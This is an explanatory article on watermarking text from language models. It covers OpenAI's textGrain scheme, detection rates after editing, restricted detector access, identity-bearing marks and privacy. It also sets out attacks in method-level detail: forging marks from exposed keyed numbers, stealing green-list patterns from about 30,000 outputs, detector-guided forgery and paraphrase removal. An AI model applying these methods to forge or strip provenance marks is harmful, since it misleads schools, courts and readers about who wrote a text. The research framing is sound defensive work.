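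OpenAI measures the strength of the watermark by the share of entropy that the key removes. In Li's example, the key changes an even choice, which has one bit of entropy, into a choice with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which has 0.88 bits, so it removes 12 per cent. The Gumbel-max rule removes all the entropy. In textGrain, an entropy budget β sets the largest share that the key may remove.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, and Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, describe the procedure. For each token, the software takes these steps:

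1. Use the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into B blocks. Fill a table of B rows and m columns with keyed Gumbel numbers.
2. Add up the model's probabilities for the tokens in each block.
3. Calculate a joint probability π(b, j) for each block b and column j. Each block must keep its total probability, and each column must receive 1/m.
4. Use the key to select one column. With ordinary randomness, draw a block from the probabilities in that column.
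5. Draw a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

Step 3 is an optimal transport problem like the one that Tsur and colleagues studied. The software maximises

Σ π(b, j) × G(b, j), subject to I(π) ≤ β × H

where G(b, j) is the Gumbel number in row b and column j, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and I(π) is the amount of entropy that knowing the column removes. If β is zero, the column has no influence and the result is ordinary sampling. A larger β lets the software favour blocks with high Gumbel numbers more strongly. Without the budget, and with one token per block and a very large number of columns, the best plan would approach the Gumbel-max rule, as Tsur and colleagues proved.

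To check a text, the detector rebuilds the table for each position and looks up the Gumbel number for the observed token's block. It converts this number into a value Y that is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in unmarked text, then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over all positions. This sum is Aaronson's score with Y in place of r. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model.

### How well OpenAI's detector finds the mark

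OpenAI's published detection rates come from favourable conditions. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection rates were substantially lower for subjects such as mathematics, which leave less choice of words.

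Dao and colleagues found that an individual key's rate can exceed the target on some kinds of text. A school that checks many essays on the same topic would therefore need to know the rate for OpenAI's actual key on that kind of writing.

In the editing test, OpenAI replaced words with synonyms in watermarked 400-token texts. Fan reports that the detector found 92 per cent of the texts before editing, 66 per cent after 10 per cent of the words had changed, and 17 per cent after 25 per cent had changed. The last figure is still well above the 1 per cent expected for unmarked text.

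The survival formula from the discussion of editing predicts about this much decline. If we assume identical texts with a 92 per cent detection rate before editing, a context length of two gives 67 per cent after a tenth of the tokens change and 24 per cent after a quarter change. A context length of three gives 57 and 13 per cent. OpenAI's results fall between the two. Real passages vary in entropy, so this doesn't establish the context length, but it suggests that textGrain is fragile mostly because it depends on neighbouring words, as the other schemes do.

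Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find that textGrain has another disadvantage in heavily edited text. With the Gumbel-max rule, the truncated test of Li, Ruan and colleagues can detect much fainter marks than a sum of scores can. With textGrain and a fixed number of columns, even the best test needs as much surviving evidence as a sum needs for the Gumbel-max mark. In the earlier example of 10,000 predictable tokens, about 40 per cent of the scores have to survive editing instead of 6 per cent.

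The loss of detectability in textGrain comes from using a small, fixed number of columns, which limits how extreme the keyed numbers can be. The entropy budget itself isn't the cause, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. Because the keyed numbers are limited in this way, OpenAI's simple sum of scores can detect the mark wherever any test can. If the number of columns grows with the length of the text, more marks become detectable, but the sum misses some of them. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that detects those too. These results apply to very long texts, so they don't show how much detection would improve for an ordinary 400-token passage.

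OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison. Meta has published comparison figures in a paper on its competing watermark, TextSeal2. The table shows the percentage of 200-token watermarked answers that each detector identified at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Qwen3.5-9B answered ELI5 questions at a temperature of 1, and Sander and colleagues adjusted the schemes so that their answers varied equally. In the last column, a smaller model drafted eight tokens at a time for the larger one to check.

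| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, the differences between SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are within the margin of error. The differences are larger under speculative decoding because the large model replaces some of the drafted tokens. Sander and colleagues gave the older schemes a second, independent key for the token that ends each round. OpenAI's method avoids most of this loss but produces about 5 per cent fewer tokens per round, which slows generation. TextSeal2 reuses what is left of the keyed numbers after drafting, so the replacement tokens carry the same watermark.

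The transport calculation in textGrain also adds delay, because it cannot start until the model has produced its probabilities. The delay was 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Sander and colleagues' implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version. Meta designed this comparison around the strengths of its own watermark, and the systems that run Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT may behave differently. Fan reports that OpenAI tested its Astra model on several benchmarks with the watermark on and found no practically meaningful decline in quality.

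### Where ChatGPT's text carries the mark

OpenAI chose a narrower launch than Anthropic. It announced that eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex would carry the watermark by default in the EU, on all plans, within weeks of 5 October. For API customers anywhere, the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on for selected models. Rijo quotes the company as saying the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI also said it would release the technology as open source and work with cloud companies that offer its models.

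Failing to find a watermark is weaker evidence for ChatGPT than for Claude because their coverage differs. A long, unedited answer from a current Claude model should carry the mark wherever the user lives, but a ChatGPT answer generated for a user in New York may never have had one. A university outside the EU would therefore learn very little when OpenAI's detector finds no mark, even if the detector works well on marked text.

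### Who can use the detectors

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors, although anyone can check images and audio for OpenAI's marks, and Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking the signed notes in Claude's files. Anthropic gives text detector access to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses that must check their own Claude output under the Act can also apply. OpenAI considers researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and gives no information about the user or the conversation.

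OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Li also told Fan that unlimited access would be a security risk, because someone could edit a text a few words at a time and resubmit it until the detector no longer found the watermark. Li thinks any wider access should limit who can use the detector and how often.

Restricting access to the test protects the watermark but gives writers accused of using AI little recourse. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that only the provider with the key can run the test, and nobody can independently confirm the result. A writer may be unable to check the text before submitting it or repeat the test afterwards. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reported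 that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

A limited public detection service seems possible. A provider could require an account, allow a few checks a day and return only "found" or "not found" for passages above a minimum length. Attackers could still open many accounts, or use another model to remove the mark, which doesn't require a detector. Users could also still misinterpret the results. For example, a teacher who gets a "found" result may not know what it implies about authorship.

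### Positive results for edited and translated text

Finding Claude's watermark in a text means that Claude probably chose enough of the words for the mark to be detected. It does not show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Anthropic states that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that it has no bearing on ownership or legal responsibility. OpenAI likewise says that its mark cannot show how much of a text came from a person and how much from a machine, or whether the content is true.

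An essay translated by Claude can carry a strong mark even if a person wrote the entire original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it copies most of the words, and these add almost no evidence of the mark because they were nearly certain given the instruction and the draft.

Aaronson's score gives a rough idea of the difference between proofreading and translation, although Claude uses another scheme. Suppose a model proofreads 1,000 tokens that a person wrote. It copies 970 and chooses the other 30 as freely as the words in the weather example. The total score averages about 1,023, while the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate is 1,075, so the detector finds the mark about 5 per cent of the time. The model would have to choose nearly 100 tokens that freely for the average to reach the threshold. A translation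 of the same length with a mean score of 1.30 per token would total 1,300, and the detector would almost certainly find the mark.

Heavier editing falls between these cases. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release, then has Claude clean up, translate or format it. The published text may then carry Claude's watermark. A journalist who took the watermark as proof that Claude wrote the release would be wrong, even though the detector worked correctly.

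A positive result can also be wrong, and how often this happens depends on how many of the checked texts are marked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens with a detector that finds 80 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked ones. If 100 passages are marked, the detector finds 80 and wrongly flags 9, so about nine in ten positive results are correct. If only 10 are marked, it finds 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. Fan therefore recommends that schools and news organisations treat a positive result only as a reason for a person to look more closely. Drafts, notes and a conversation with the writer can show how the text was written, which the watermark cannot.

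## Forged marks and marks learned by other models

Someone can put a model's mark in text the model never wrote, and a detector can correctly find it. This is called forgery or spoofing. It harms the provider if abuse or dangerous instructions seem to come from its model. It can also harm a writer, for example if an opponent circulates a doctored copy of the writer's article that tests positive. Large-scale forgery would also weaken genuine results, since a provider could dismiss any embarrassing text as a fake.

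### One key for marking and detecting

The Gumbel-max detector computes a number for each token from the key and the preceding tokens, and the generator uses the same numbers. Anyone who can run the detector freely can therefore find which words would score highly and choose those. They don't need the provider's model, because any open model can supply the probabilities.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, mainly addresses the problem of whether to publish a watermark's key. Publishing the key would invite forgery, but if it stays secret, only the provider can check for the watermark. A patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records has to send the summary to the provider. If a court wants to know whether a company's model wrote a harmful text, it has to rely on the accused company to run the test.

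In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a forger gains from seeing the keyed numbers. They tried to make 1,000 human-written answers, averaging 220 tokens, pass as marked at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. When a small open model rewrote the answers using the Gumbel-max rule and the exposed numbers, 95 per cent passed. Replacing only a tenth of the words with higher-scoring alternatives made 56 per cent pass. Without the keyed numbers, at most 0.2 per cent passed.

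### Changing what a marked text says

A forger without the key can change the meaning of text that the model wrote. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of turning marked praise into harsh criticism. Inserting a person's name into a damaging sentence can have a similar effect.

Such edits barely affect the score. In the earlier 200-token text, with a mean score of 1.3 and a context length of four, replacing one token lowers the average total only from 260 to 258.5, still far above the threshold of 234. A mark that survives honest proofreading will also survive a malicious edit of the same size, because the score depends on how many words have changed and not on what they mean.

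One remedy is to add a fragile mark with its own key, as Feng and colleagues do in work described by Milis and colleagues. Light edits damage the fragile mark but leave the robust one, so a text with only the robust mark has probably been altered. This can alert a reader to the changed review, but a corrected spelling would trigger the same warning.

### Watermark stealing

Forgers can also learn a mark's statistical patterns from many outputs, without finding the key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this for green-list schemes at a time when they knew of no provider using a text watermark. Their program compares how often each token follows a given context in marked text and in ordinary text. Tokens that are unexpectedly common in the marked text are probably green, and the forger then makes them more likely in the output of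 their own model.

The attack used 30,000 marked responses of up to 800 tokens, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. About 10,000 responses gave nearly the same results. The table shows how often the forgeries succeeded when Mistral-7B imitated the mark of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand flagged it and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10.

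| Green-list scheme | What determines the list, besides the key | Creative writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 79% | 85% |
| Hard (no red tokens) | Preceding token | 89% | 90% |
| Soft | Preceding token | 82% | 89% |
| SelfHash | The candidate and one token from a group of four | 81% | 83% |
| Sum | Three preceding tokens together | 54% | 63% |

Researchers had considered SelfHash safe from this kind of attack. It uses the three preceding tokens and the candidate, but the list depends only on the candidate and whichever of the four tokens has the smallest hash value. The program exploited this, and its success rate fell from around 80 per cent to below 50 when that step was removed.

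The results in the harmful column are particularly awkward for providers because training the original model to refuse harmful requests offered no protection. The forger's model learned the mark from harmless answers, then wrote the harmful text itself.

The stolen information also helped to remove marks. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed the mark from at most 3 per cent of long texts marked with SelfHash, but from 76 to 90 per cent when it avoided tokens that were probably green. A scheme that is easy to imitate may therefore also lose its resistance to paraphrase.

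### Why a short context is easier to learn

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible one-token contexts and 10^15 three-token contexts. The 30,000 responses contain at most 24 million tokens, so a one-token context appears at most 240 times on average, and almost all three-token contexts never appear. Common phrases recur, but a forger writing about a new subject will soon reach contexts missing from the collection.

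Under the Gumbel-max rule, a run of k + 1 tokens has the same score wherever it appears. When k is 1, these runs are pairs of tokens, and a forger with a large collection of pairs has considerable freedom in what to write. When k is 4, the forger has to reuse runs of five tokens, which is much more restrictive, but editing also destroys the mark more easily.

Jovanović and colleagues thought that distortion-free marks might be harder to steal, because their stealing method relies on changes in word frequencies. But they warned that the frequencies can still change when a provider uses a single key.

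Milis and colleagues later tried the method on TextSeal's two-key version of the Gumbel-max rule. It forged the mark on most of the human-written texts when the context length was two, but succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time when it was three.

The result for three tokens is encouraging, but it comes from one forging method designed for green lists, and a better method might succeed more often. Context length can't be the only explanation, since the Sum scheme also uses three tokens and was forged far more often. Jovanović and colleagues tested strong green lists, which multiplied the odds of a green token by about 55. The Sum scheme ignores the order of the three tokens, so a forger has fewer contexts to learn, whereas TextSeal treats each order as a separate context.

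### How another model picks up the mark

A model can learn the frequencies from watermarked text without anyone deliberately analysing them. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally probable after a certain phrase, but the key always selects "overcast". A model trained on many such outputs will learn to predict "overcast" there, because it is trained to predict the next token. It will then reproduce the choice without having the key.

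Gu and colleagues studied this kind of learning in 2024. That same year, Sander and colleagues called a mark "radioactive" if training on marked text gives a model a detectable preference for the same tokens.

In their TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues tested this using distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's outputs. The teacher was the DeepSeek model from their comparison of long mathematical solutions. It attempted 5,000 problems under each of three marks and again without a mark. All the marks had a context length of three. Sander and colleagues then discarded wrong, incomplete and repetitive solutions and trained the student, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rest.

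To look for the mark, they ran the student on its training solutions and recorded its most probable token at each position. They used the key to score these predictions rather than the teacher's words. If a context recurred within a solution, they scored only its first occurrence, since the student might have copied the earlier continuation. They also counted each combination of context and predicted token only once across all solutions. This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million scores for each mark.

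| Teacher's mark | Solutions used for training | p-value of the student's predictions | Student's score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 2 × 10^(−25) | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 2 × 10^(−36) | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3 × 10^(−14) | 75.2% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% |

The student scored 64.5 per cent before training, so the marked solutions still taught it mathematics. TextSeal had the lowest p-value partly because its student trained on more text and because it uses entropy weighting. When Sander and colleagues gave every student the same amount of text, the plain Gumbel-max mark was the strongest. The key and the probabilities fully determine its choices, which gives the student a more consistent pattern to learn.

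The exact figure for TextSeal is uncertain because a comparison of entropy weightings in the same paper gives 3.7 × 10^(−110) for what appears to be the same test. Either value would rule out chance if the test's assumptions hold.

These p-values can make the student seem more strongly marked than it is. With more than a million scores, the Gumbel-max result corresponds to an average of only about 1.008 per token, compared with 1 for unmarked text. If the student's own writing carried the mark this faintly, a detector would need at least 200,000 tokens to find it reliably at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An essay by this student would almost certainly not be mistaken for the teacher's work.

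### Evidence of copying and a route to forgery

A learned mark could help a provider show that a competitor had trained on its outputs without permission. The test requires the competitor's predictions, which are easy to obtain if the model is open but may not be available if it is closed. Sander and colleagues also had the exact solutions used in training, whereas a real provider would have to guess which of its outputs the competitor had collected, perhaps by searching the logs of suspicious accounts.

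A company that collects text from the web may also train on marked answers without knowing it, because people publish them on websites. A positive test would therefore be evidence that marked text was in the training data, but not that the company deliberately copied the provider's model.

The key itself could also skew the test. Dao and colleagues found that some keys give slightly high numbers to common phrases, and a bias of less than 1 per cent matters when there are a million scores. Sander and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their keys on unmarked text beforehand. A provider making an accusation should also run the test on similar models that cannot have learned from its outputs, and show that they score normally.

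Forgers can use the same learning process. *DITTO* (2025) trains a model on marked text and uses what it learns to forge the mark, with a setting that controls the forgery's strength. When it forged SynthID-Text's mark, the resulting text had p-values comparable to those of text from the original marked model. A deliberate forger can therefore produce a stronger signal than the faint one in the TextSeal experiment.

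An attack that works on one version of SynthID-Text may not work on Gemini or Claude. Its success also depends on context length, and Anthropic has not published the length it uses. A longer context should make forgery harder, but it should also leave less of the mark for the provider to find in a competitor's model.

### Using several keys

A provider can draw a key at random from a small set for each response, so that the responses a forger collects contain a mix of patterns. Jovanović and colleagues found this defence rather weak. With four keys and the same 30,000 responses in total, they still forged the SelfHash watermark in 68 per cent of creative writing tests and 73 per cent of harmful ones. They also cite Pang and colleagues, who showed that changing keys between responses can make the watermark easier to remove, because an attacker can average out the differences between keys and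 recover what the model would write without a mark.

Using several keys may be more useful for recognising forgeries afterwards. Milis and colleagues describe a scheme by Aremu and colleagues in which a genuine text matches only one key. A forgery learned from a collection of texts marked with different keys tends to match several, so it can be identified.

Replacing the key regularly limits the damage from a leak, since an old key cannot be used to forge a mark on text presented as new. However, the detector must keep the old keys to check older texts, and each additional key increases the chance that unmarked text will score highly. With 24 monthly keys, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1 per cent raises the threshold for 200 tokens from 234 to about 251. The detection rate for text with a mean score of 1.3 per token then falls from 94 to about 70 per cent. A reliable publication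 date would avoid most of this loss by identifying which key to try, but copied text often has no such date.

### Limiting what the detector reveals

Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their detectors. Experiments by Milis and colleagues suggest that what a detector returns matters at least as much as who can query it. When their detector returned only "marked" or "not marked", forgery from human-written text succeeded at most 0.6 per cent of the time with the single-key Gumbel-max mark. Returning a p-value is almost as risky as returning every token's score, because a forger can use small changes in the p-value to find which words help.

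A detector that answers only yes or no gives less protection against removal. Paraphrasing removed the mark 81 per cent of the time when the attacker had access to such a detector, compared with 70 per cent without it.

*RLSpoofer* (2026) notes that forgery guided by a detector usually takes many queries, so limits on detector use can slow it down. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a forger who submits unrelated texts needs about a thousand attempts to get a false positive, which would take about 200 days at five checks a day. But five checks are plenty for someone who has already learned the mark. When Jovanović and colleagues used a yes-or-no detector to choose the best of five forgeries, their success rates rose from 73–94 per cent to 98–100 per cent.

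### Publishing half of the mark

Milis and colleagues propose publishing a detector for one of TextSeal's two keys and keeping the other key secret. TextSeal uses each key for about half of the tokens, so the two detection scores should be about equal in genuinely watermarked text. A forger guided by the public detector raises the public score, but the private score stays at the level of unmarked text.

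To test whether the gap is too large, the provider swaps the public and private scores at randomly chosen positions and repeats this 50,000 times. Swapping makes no systematic difference in a genuine text, because each token was equally likely to use either key. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps after swapping, someone has probably tampered with the text. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test wrongly flagged 0.17 per cent of 5,992 genuine marked texts as forged.

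In the main experiment, forgers replaced a fifth of the words in human-written answers, which fooled the public detector 99 per cent of the time. Of these forgeries, 19 per cent also passed both of the provider's tests. Forgers who stopped before the gap became too obvious succeeded in up to 45 per cent of cases.

The public detector is also weaker than the full one because it uses only half of the signal. It missed 9 per cent of unedited marked answers averaging about 360 tokens, compared with 1.7 per cent for the full detector. When given only the first 100 tokens, it detected a quarter of the answers, compared with 58 per cent for the full detector.

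Splitting the key mainly protects the provider, who can later show that a text is probably forged. A reader who has only the public detector will still believe the forgery, and a writer accused because of the forgery depends on the provider to run the private tests. A provider that wants to disown a text also has a reason to call it forged, a conflict of interest that Fairoze and colleagues wanted to avoid.

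### Signatures that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues separate marking from detection with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which creates signatures, and a public key, which can check them but not create them. The provider can publish the second key without giving anyone the means to sign. Their software hides a signature in the text as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block, 16 or 32 characters long in the experiments.
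2. The software computes a hash of the block and signs it with the secret key. The result is a string of 328 bits. A further calculation makes the bits look random.
3. The model proposes the next block of text. If the block's hash matches the next one or two bits of the signature, the software keeps it. Otherwise, the model tries again.
4. The software repeats this until the text contains the whole signature.

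The detector recomputes the hashes, recovers the signature and checks it against the opening block. With one bit per block, half of the proposals match, so the model generates about twice as much text as it outputs. With two bits, a quarter match, so it generates about four times as much.

Predictable text can stop this process. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", so another attempt will probably give the same hash. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to repair a few wrong bits, so the software can accept a block that doesn't match. Allowing two such errors lengthened the string to 360 bits.

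A complete signature took about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. Ordinary answers are often much shorter, and under the EU's Code, free-form text should carry marks from just over 200 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed no clear loss of quality, even with the more compact signatures.

The signature is also fragile. Each hash depends on the earlier blocks, so changing one character near the beginning can scramble most of the bits that follow, far more than the code can repair. Longer texts can carry several signatures, and the detector needs only one intact copy, but changing a word every few hundred tokens removes them all.

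This fragility makes it harder to change what a signed passage says, but the signature covers only the opening block, and the proof rules out only forgeries that share no run of that length with genuine output. A forger might therefore copy a genuine opening and its signature, then add different text. The detector also accepts a document if any part contains a valid signature, so it should show readers which part it has checked.

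Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme yet combines public checking with speed and robustness to editing. For now, embedded signatures are better suited to long documents that a publisher wants readers to verify than to essays whose authors want to hide the source of the text.

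## What recoverable randomness reveals about users

Using several keys can help a provider recognise forgeries, but it can also let the provider identify customers. If every account has its own key, the detector can try each key on a text, and a high score points to the account that requested the text. A separate key for each day would show when the model wrote it. Researchers call these multi-bit marks because they carry a message, such as an account number or a date. Twenty bits can number about a million accounts.

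The provider can feed the account number into the pseudorandom function along with one master key, instead of storing a million keys. It can also compute one list of keyed numbers for the whole vocabulary and rotate the list by the account number, as Fernandez and colleagues did. Rotation saves work because the detector computes the list once for each position and reads every account's score from it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 rotations, which can encode about 17 bits.

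### Why many keys produce false matches

If a detector tests N keys and wrongly matches a text with each one with probability α, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − α)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−Nα). With a million keys and a false positive rate of one in a million for each, this comes to 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. A rate that would be very strict for a single key therefore links most human-written texts to at least one customer.

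To keep the overall chance at 1 per cent, the provider has to divide 1 per cent by the number of keys. The table shows roughly how many tokens are then needed for Aaronson's score to find the right key in 95 per cent of marked texts. It uses two earlier examples, the text with two candidates at each step and the one with the three weather words.

| Keys | Rate allowed for each key | Tokens needed, probabilities 0.87 and 0.13 | Tokens needed, weather words |
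|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 210 | 35 |
| 3,650 (one for each day in ten years) | 1 in 365,000 | 520 | 85 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 710 | 120 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 950 | 160 |

The text length needed to trace an account grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, so going from a million accounts to a billion adds about a third. Short texts are much harder to trace. Suppose a service with a million accounts produces a 200-token text with a mean score of 1.3 per token. The true account's total averages 260, but the highest total among the other accounts is typically around 275, so the top-scoring account is the wrong one more than four times in five. Raising the threshold to 290 limits false matches to 1 per cent overall, but the detector then finds the true account only about 4 per cent of the time.

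These figures assume that every key behaves like a fresh set of random numbers on every text. But a million keys would include many of the bad keys that Dao and colleagues found, and users with those keys could repeatedly appear to be the source of text they never requested.

### Separating detection from identification

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, tested a single detector that decides both whether a text is marked and whose key it carries. They applied the Gumbel-max rule to answers from Guanaco-7b. The detector scored each text under every key and, if the highest score passed a threshold, reported a mark and named the key that gave that score. Fu and Russell chose the thresholds on one set of 500 samples, tested them on another, and averaged the results over mixtures ranging from no marked texts to all marked texts. The false positive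 rate rose from 17.8 per cent with 20 keys to 29.5 per cent with 2,000.

The rates are this high partly because Fu and Russell searched for thresholds that worked well on their samples rather than fixing the false positive rate in advance. A provider could lower the rates with a stricter threshold but would miss more marked texts. Fu and Russell describe the growth as exponential, but their bound has the same form as the formula above, so it rises in proportion to the number of keys while the risk is small, then levels off as it approaches 1.

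Their remedy puts two marks in each text, one common to all customers and one specific to the customer. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which mark each new token is assigned to. The detector first tests the common mark with a single key, so the number of customers does not affect the false positive rate. With 1,000 customer keys, this reduced the rate from 23.1 to 10.9 per cent. Also requiring a high score on the customer's mark reduced it to 9.2 per cent, and with this condition the rate did not rise between 20 and 2,000 keys. But each mark gets only about half of the tokens, and the share of texts with a fully correct verdict, including the right customer, fell from 75.4 per cent with the single test to 71.5 per cent with the basic version of the remedy.

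The remedy protects people who never used the model better than it protects the model's customers. In the basic version, once the detector finds the common mark, it selects the highest-scoring customer, even if that score is low. An edited answer may keep enough of the common mark to be detected but too little of the personal mark to identify the right customer.

### Writing an account number in pieces

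A provider can avoid testing every account by dividing the message into pieces and letting each token carry one piece. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *StealthInk*, do this for messages that contain a user ID, the time and the identity of the model. For each token, the software takes these steps:

1. Use the key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary and to choose one piece of the message.
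2. Cut the shuffled vocabulary into equal slices, one for each value the piece could have. A two-bit piece needs four slices.
3. Lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in their shuffled order, with lengths equal to their probabilities. Find the stretch that belongs to the slice for the actual message.
4. Set the probability in that stretch to zero and double it in the mirror-image stretch. Where the two overlap, leave it unchanged.
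5. Draw the token from the new probabilities.

If the slice covers the line from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the software doubles the part from 0.7 to 0.9. Jiang and colleagues prove that each token keeps its original probability on average over the shuffles, so the scheme is distortion-free for one token. The detector repeats the shuffles and, for each piece of the message, looks for the slice that contains suspiciously few tokens. A 24-bit message split into two-bit pieces has 12 pieces with four possible values each, so the detector compares 48 values instead of 16.8 million complete messages.

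Jiang and colleagues tested 24-bit messages in texts of 300 tokens. A marked text had a 0.98 chance of scoring higher than an unmarked one, and the detector read 92 per cent of the bits correctly. This accuracy is of limited use for identifying a person. If errors in different bits were independent, all 24 bits would be right in only about 13.5 per cent of texts, and one wrong bit can point to someone else's account. The provider could use some of the bits for error correction, but at an error rate of 8 per cent, even an ideal code could carry only about 14 reliable bits, enough for roughly 20,000 accounts.

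StealthInk puts the fastest-changing part of the time, the seconds or milliseconds, into the first tokens of a response, so a user who repeats a prompt gets different answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that this also hinders forgery, because a forger would need roughly 100,000 answers to one prompt, all from the same account and within a second or less. Preventing forgery is especially important for an identity mark, because a forger could make a text appear to come from a particular innocent customer. Research on multi-bit marks has continued in 2026 with MirrorMark, from the same group, and CertMark, from Batorski and colleagues.

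### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about identity

Anthropic states that neither Claude's mark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI's text detector cannot determine who created a text. OpenAI gives a similar assurance about its public tool for images and audio.

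Anthropic's promise is stronger because it covers the watermark and the key, while OpenAI's statements are mainly about what its detector can report. In principle, a company could tell outsiders only whether a watermark was found and still read an account number from the same text. A promise about the detector's output wouldn't rule this out, though no published evidence suggests that OpenAI does it.

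Outsiders cannot check either promise directly because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Even the organisations that Anthropic gives access to would see the detector's result but not how many keys it had tried.

Independent researchers could still look for indirect evidence of personal keys by requesting thousands of continuations of the same sentence through each of two accounts and comparing how often each word appears. If all customers share one key, it shifts the model's choices in the same direction for everyone after the same few words. Clear differences between the accounts would therefore suggest personal keys, although different versions of the model could also cause them. Matching frequencies would be evidence against personal keys only for the accounts tested, since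 a provider could give personal keys to selected customers.

Fu and Russell see both a danger and a benefit in identity marks. People sometimes ask a model to rephrase their writing so that nobody will recognise them, and a personal mark could lead back to their account. But a provider that disclosed its use of these marks could trace spam to an account and close that account without monitoring every customer's requests. That benefit disappears if the provider keeps searchable logs, because it can use them to find out who requested a text.

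### What an unmarked text shows about its random draws

Even without a key, a text contains some information about the random numbers that produced it. Suppose ordinary software applies the Gumbel-max rule to "grey", "overcast" and "damp", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and writes "overcast". Anyone who knows these probabilities can infer that "overcast" had the largest sum of log-probability and Gumbel noise. Many different combinations of noise values would have given the same result, so the text only narrows down what the values could have been.

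Once we know which token won the race, we can calculate the exact distribution of the noise. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so each losing token's time equals the winning time plus an independent exponential time at that token's own rate. If "overcast" wins, its random number r averages 0.77, while the averages for "grey" and "damp" fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and 0.42, respectively.

Ravfogel and others used this conditional distribution in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to study what a model would have written if it had been altered but the sampling noise had stayed the same. Their method draws noise consistent with the original text, then runs the altered model with that noise. The original model always reproduces the original text with the same noise, so any difference comes from the alteration. Ravfogel and others found that changes intended to be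 narrow often had side effects elsewhere in the text.

Suppose the alteration changes the three weather probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A fresh draw from the altered model produces "overcast" one time in five, so the word would usually change by chance alone. If the draw instead reuses noise inferred from the original text, the altered model keeps "overcast" two times in three.

The answer also depends on how we assume the random numbers choose words. In the example, when the altered model drops "overcast", the Gumbel-max rule replaces it with "grey" about four times out of five and with "damp" otherwise. But a sampler that picks a point on a line of words, in the order "grey", "damp", "overcast", always replaces "overcast" with "damp". We cannot tell from the original text which answer is right, because both samplers were equally likely to produce it.

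### When a text singles out its seed

If the noise could take any value, no text could determine it exactly. But ordinary software computes all of its noise from a seed, and a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The probability that a particular wrong seed would produce the same text is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

Surprisal expresses that probability in bits. If we add up −log₂ of each chosen token's probability and get S bits, a wrong seed matches the text with probability 2^(−S). The average number of wrong 32-bit seeds that remain is therefore about

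2^32 × 2^(−S) = 2^(32 − S)

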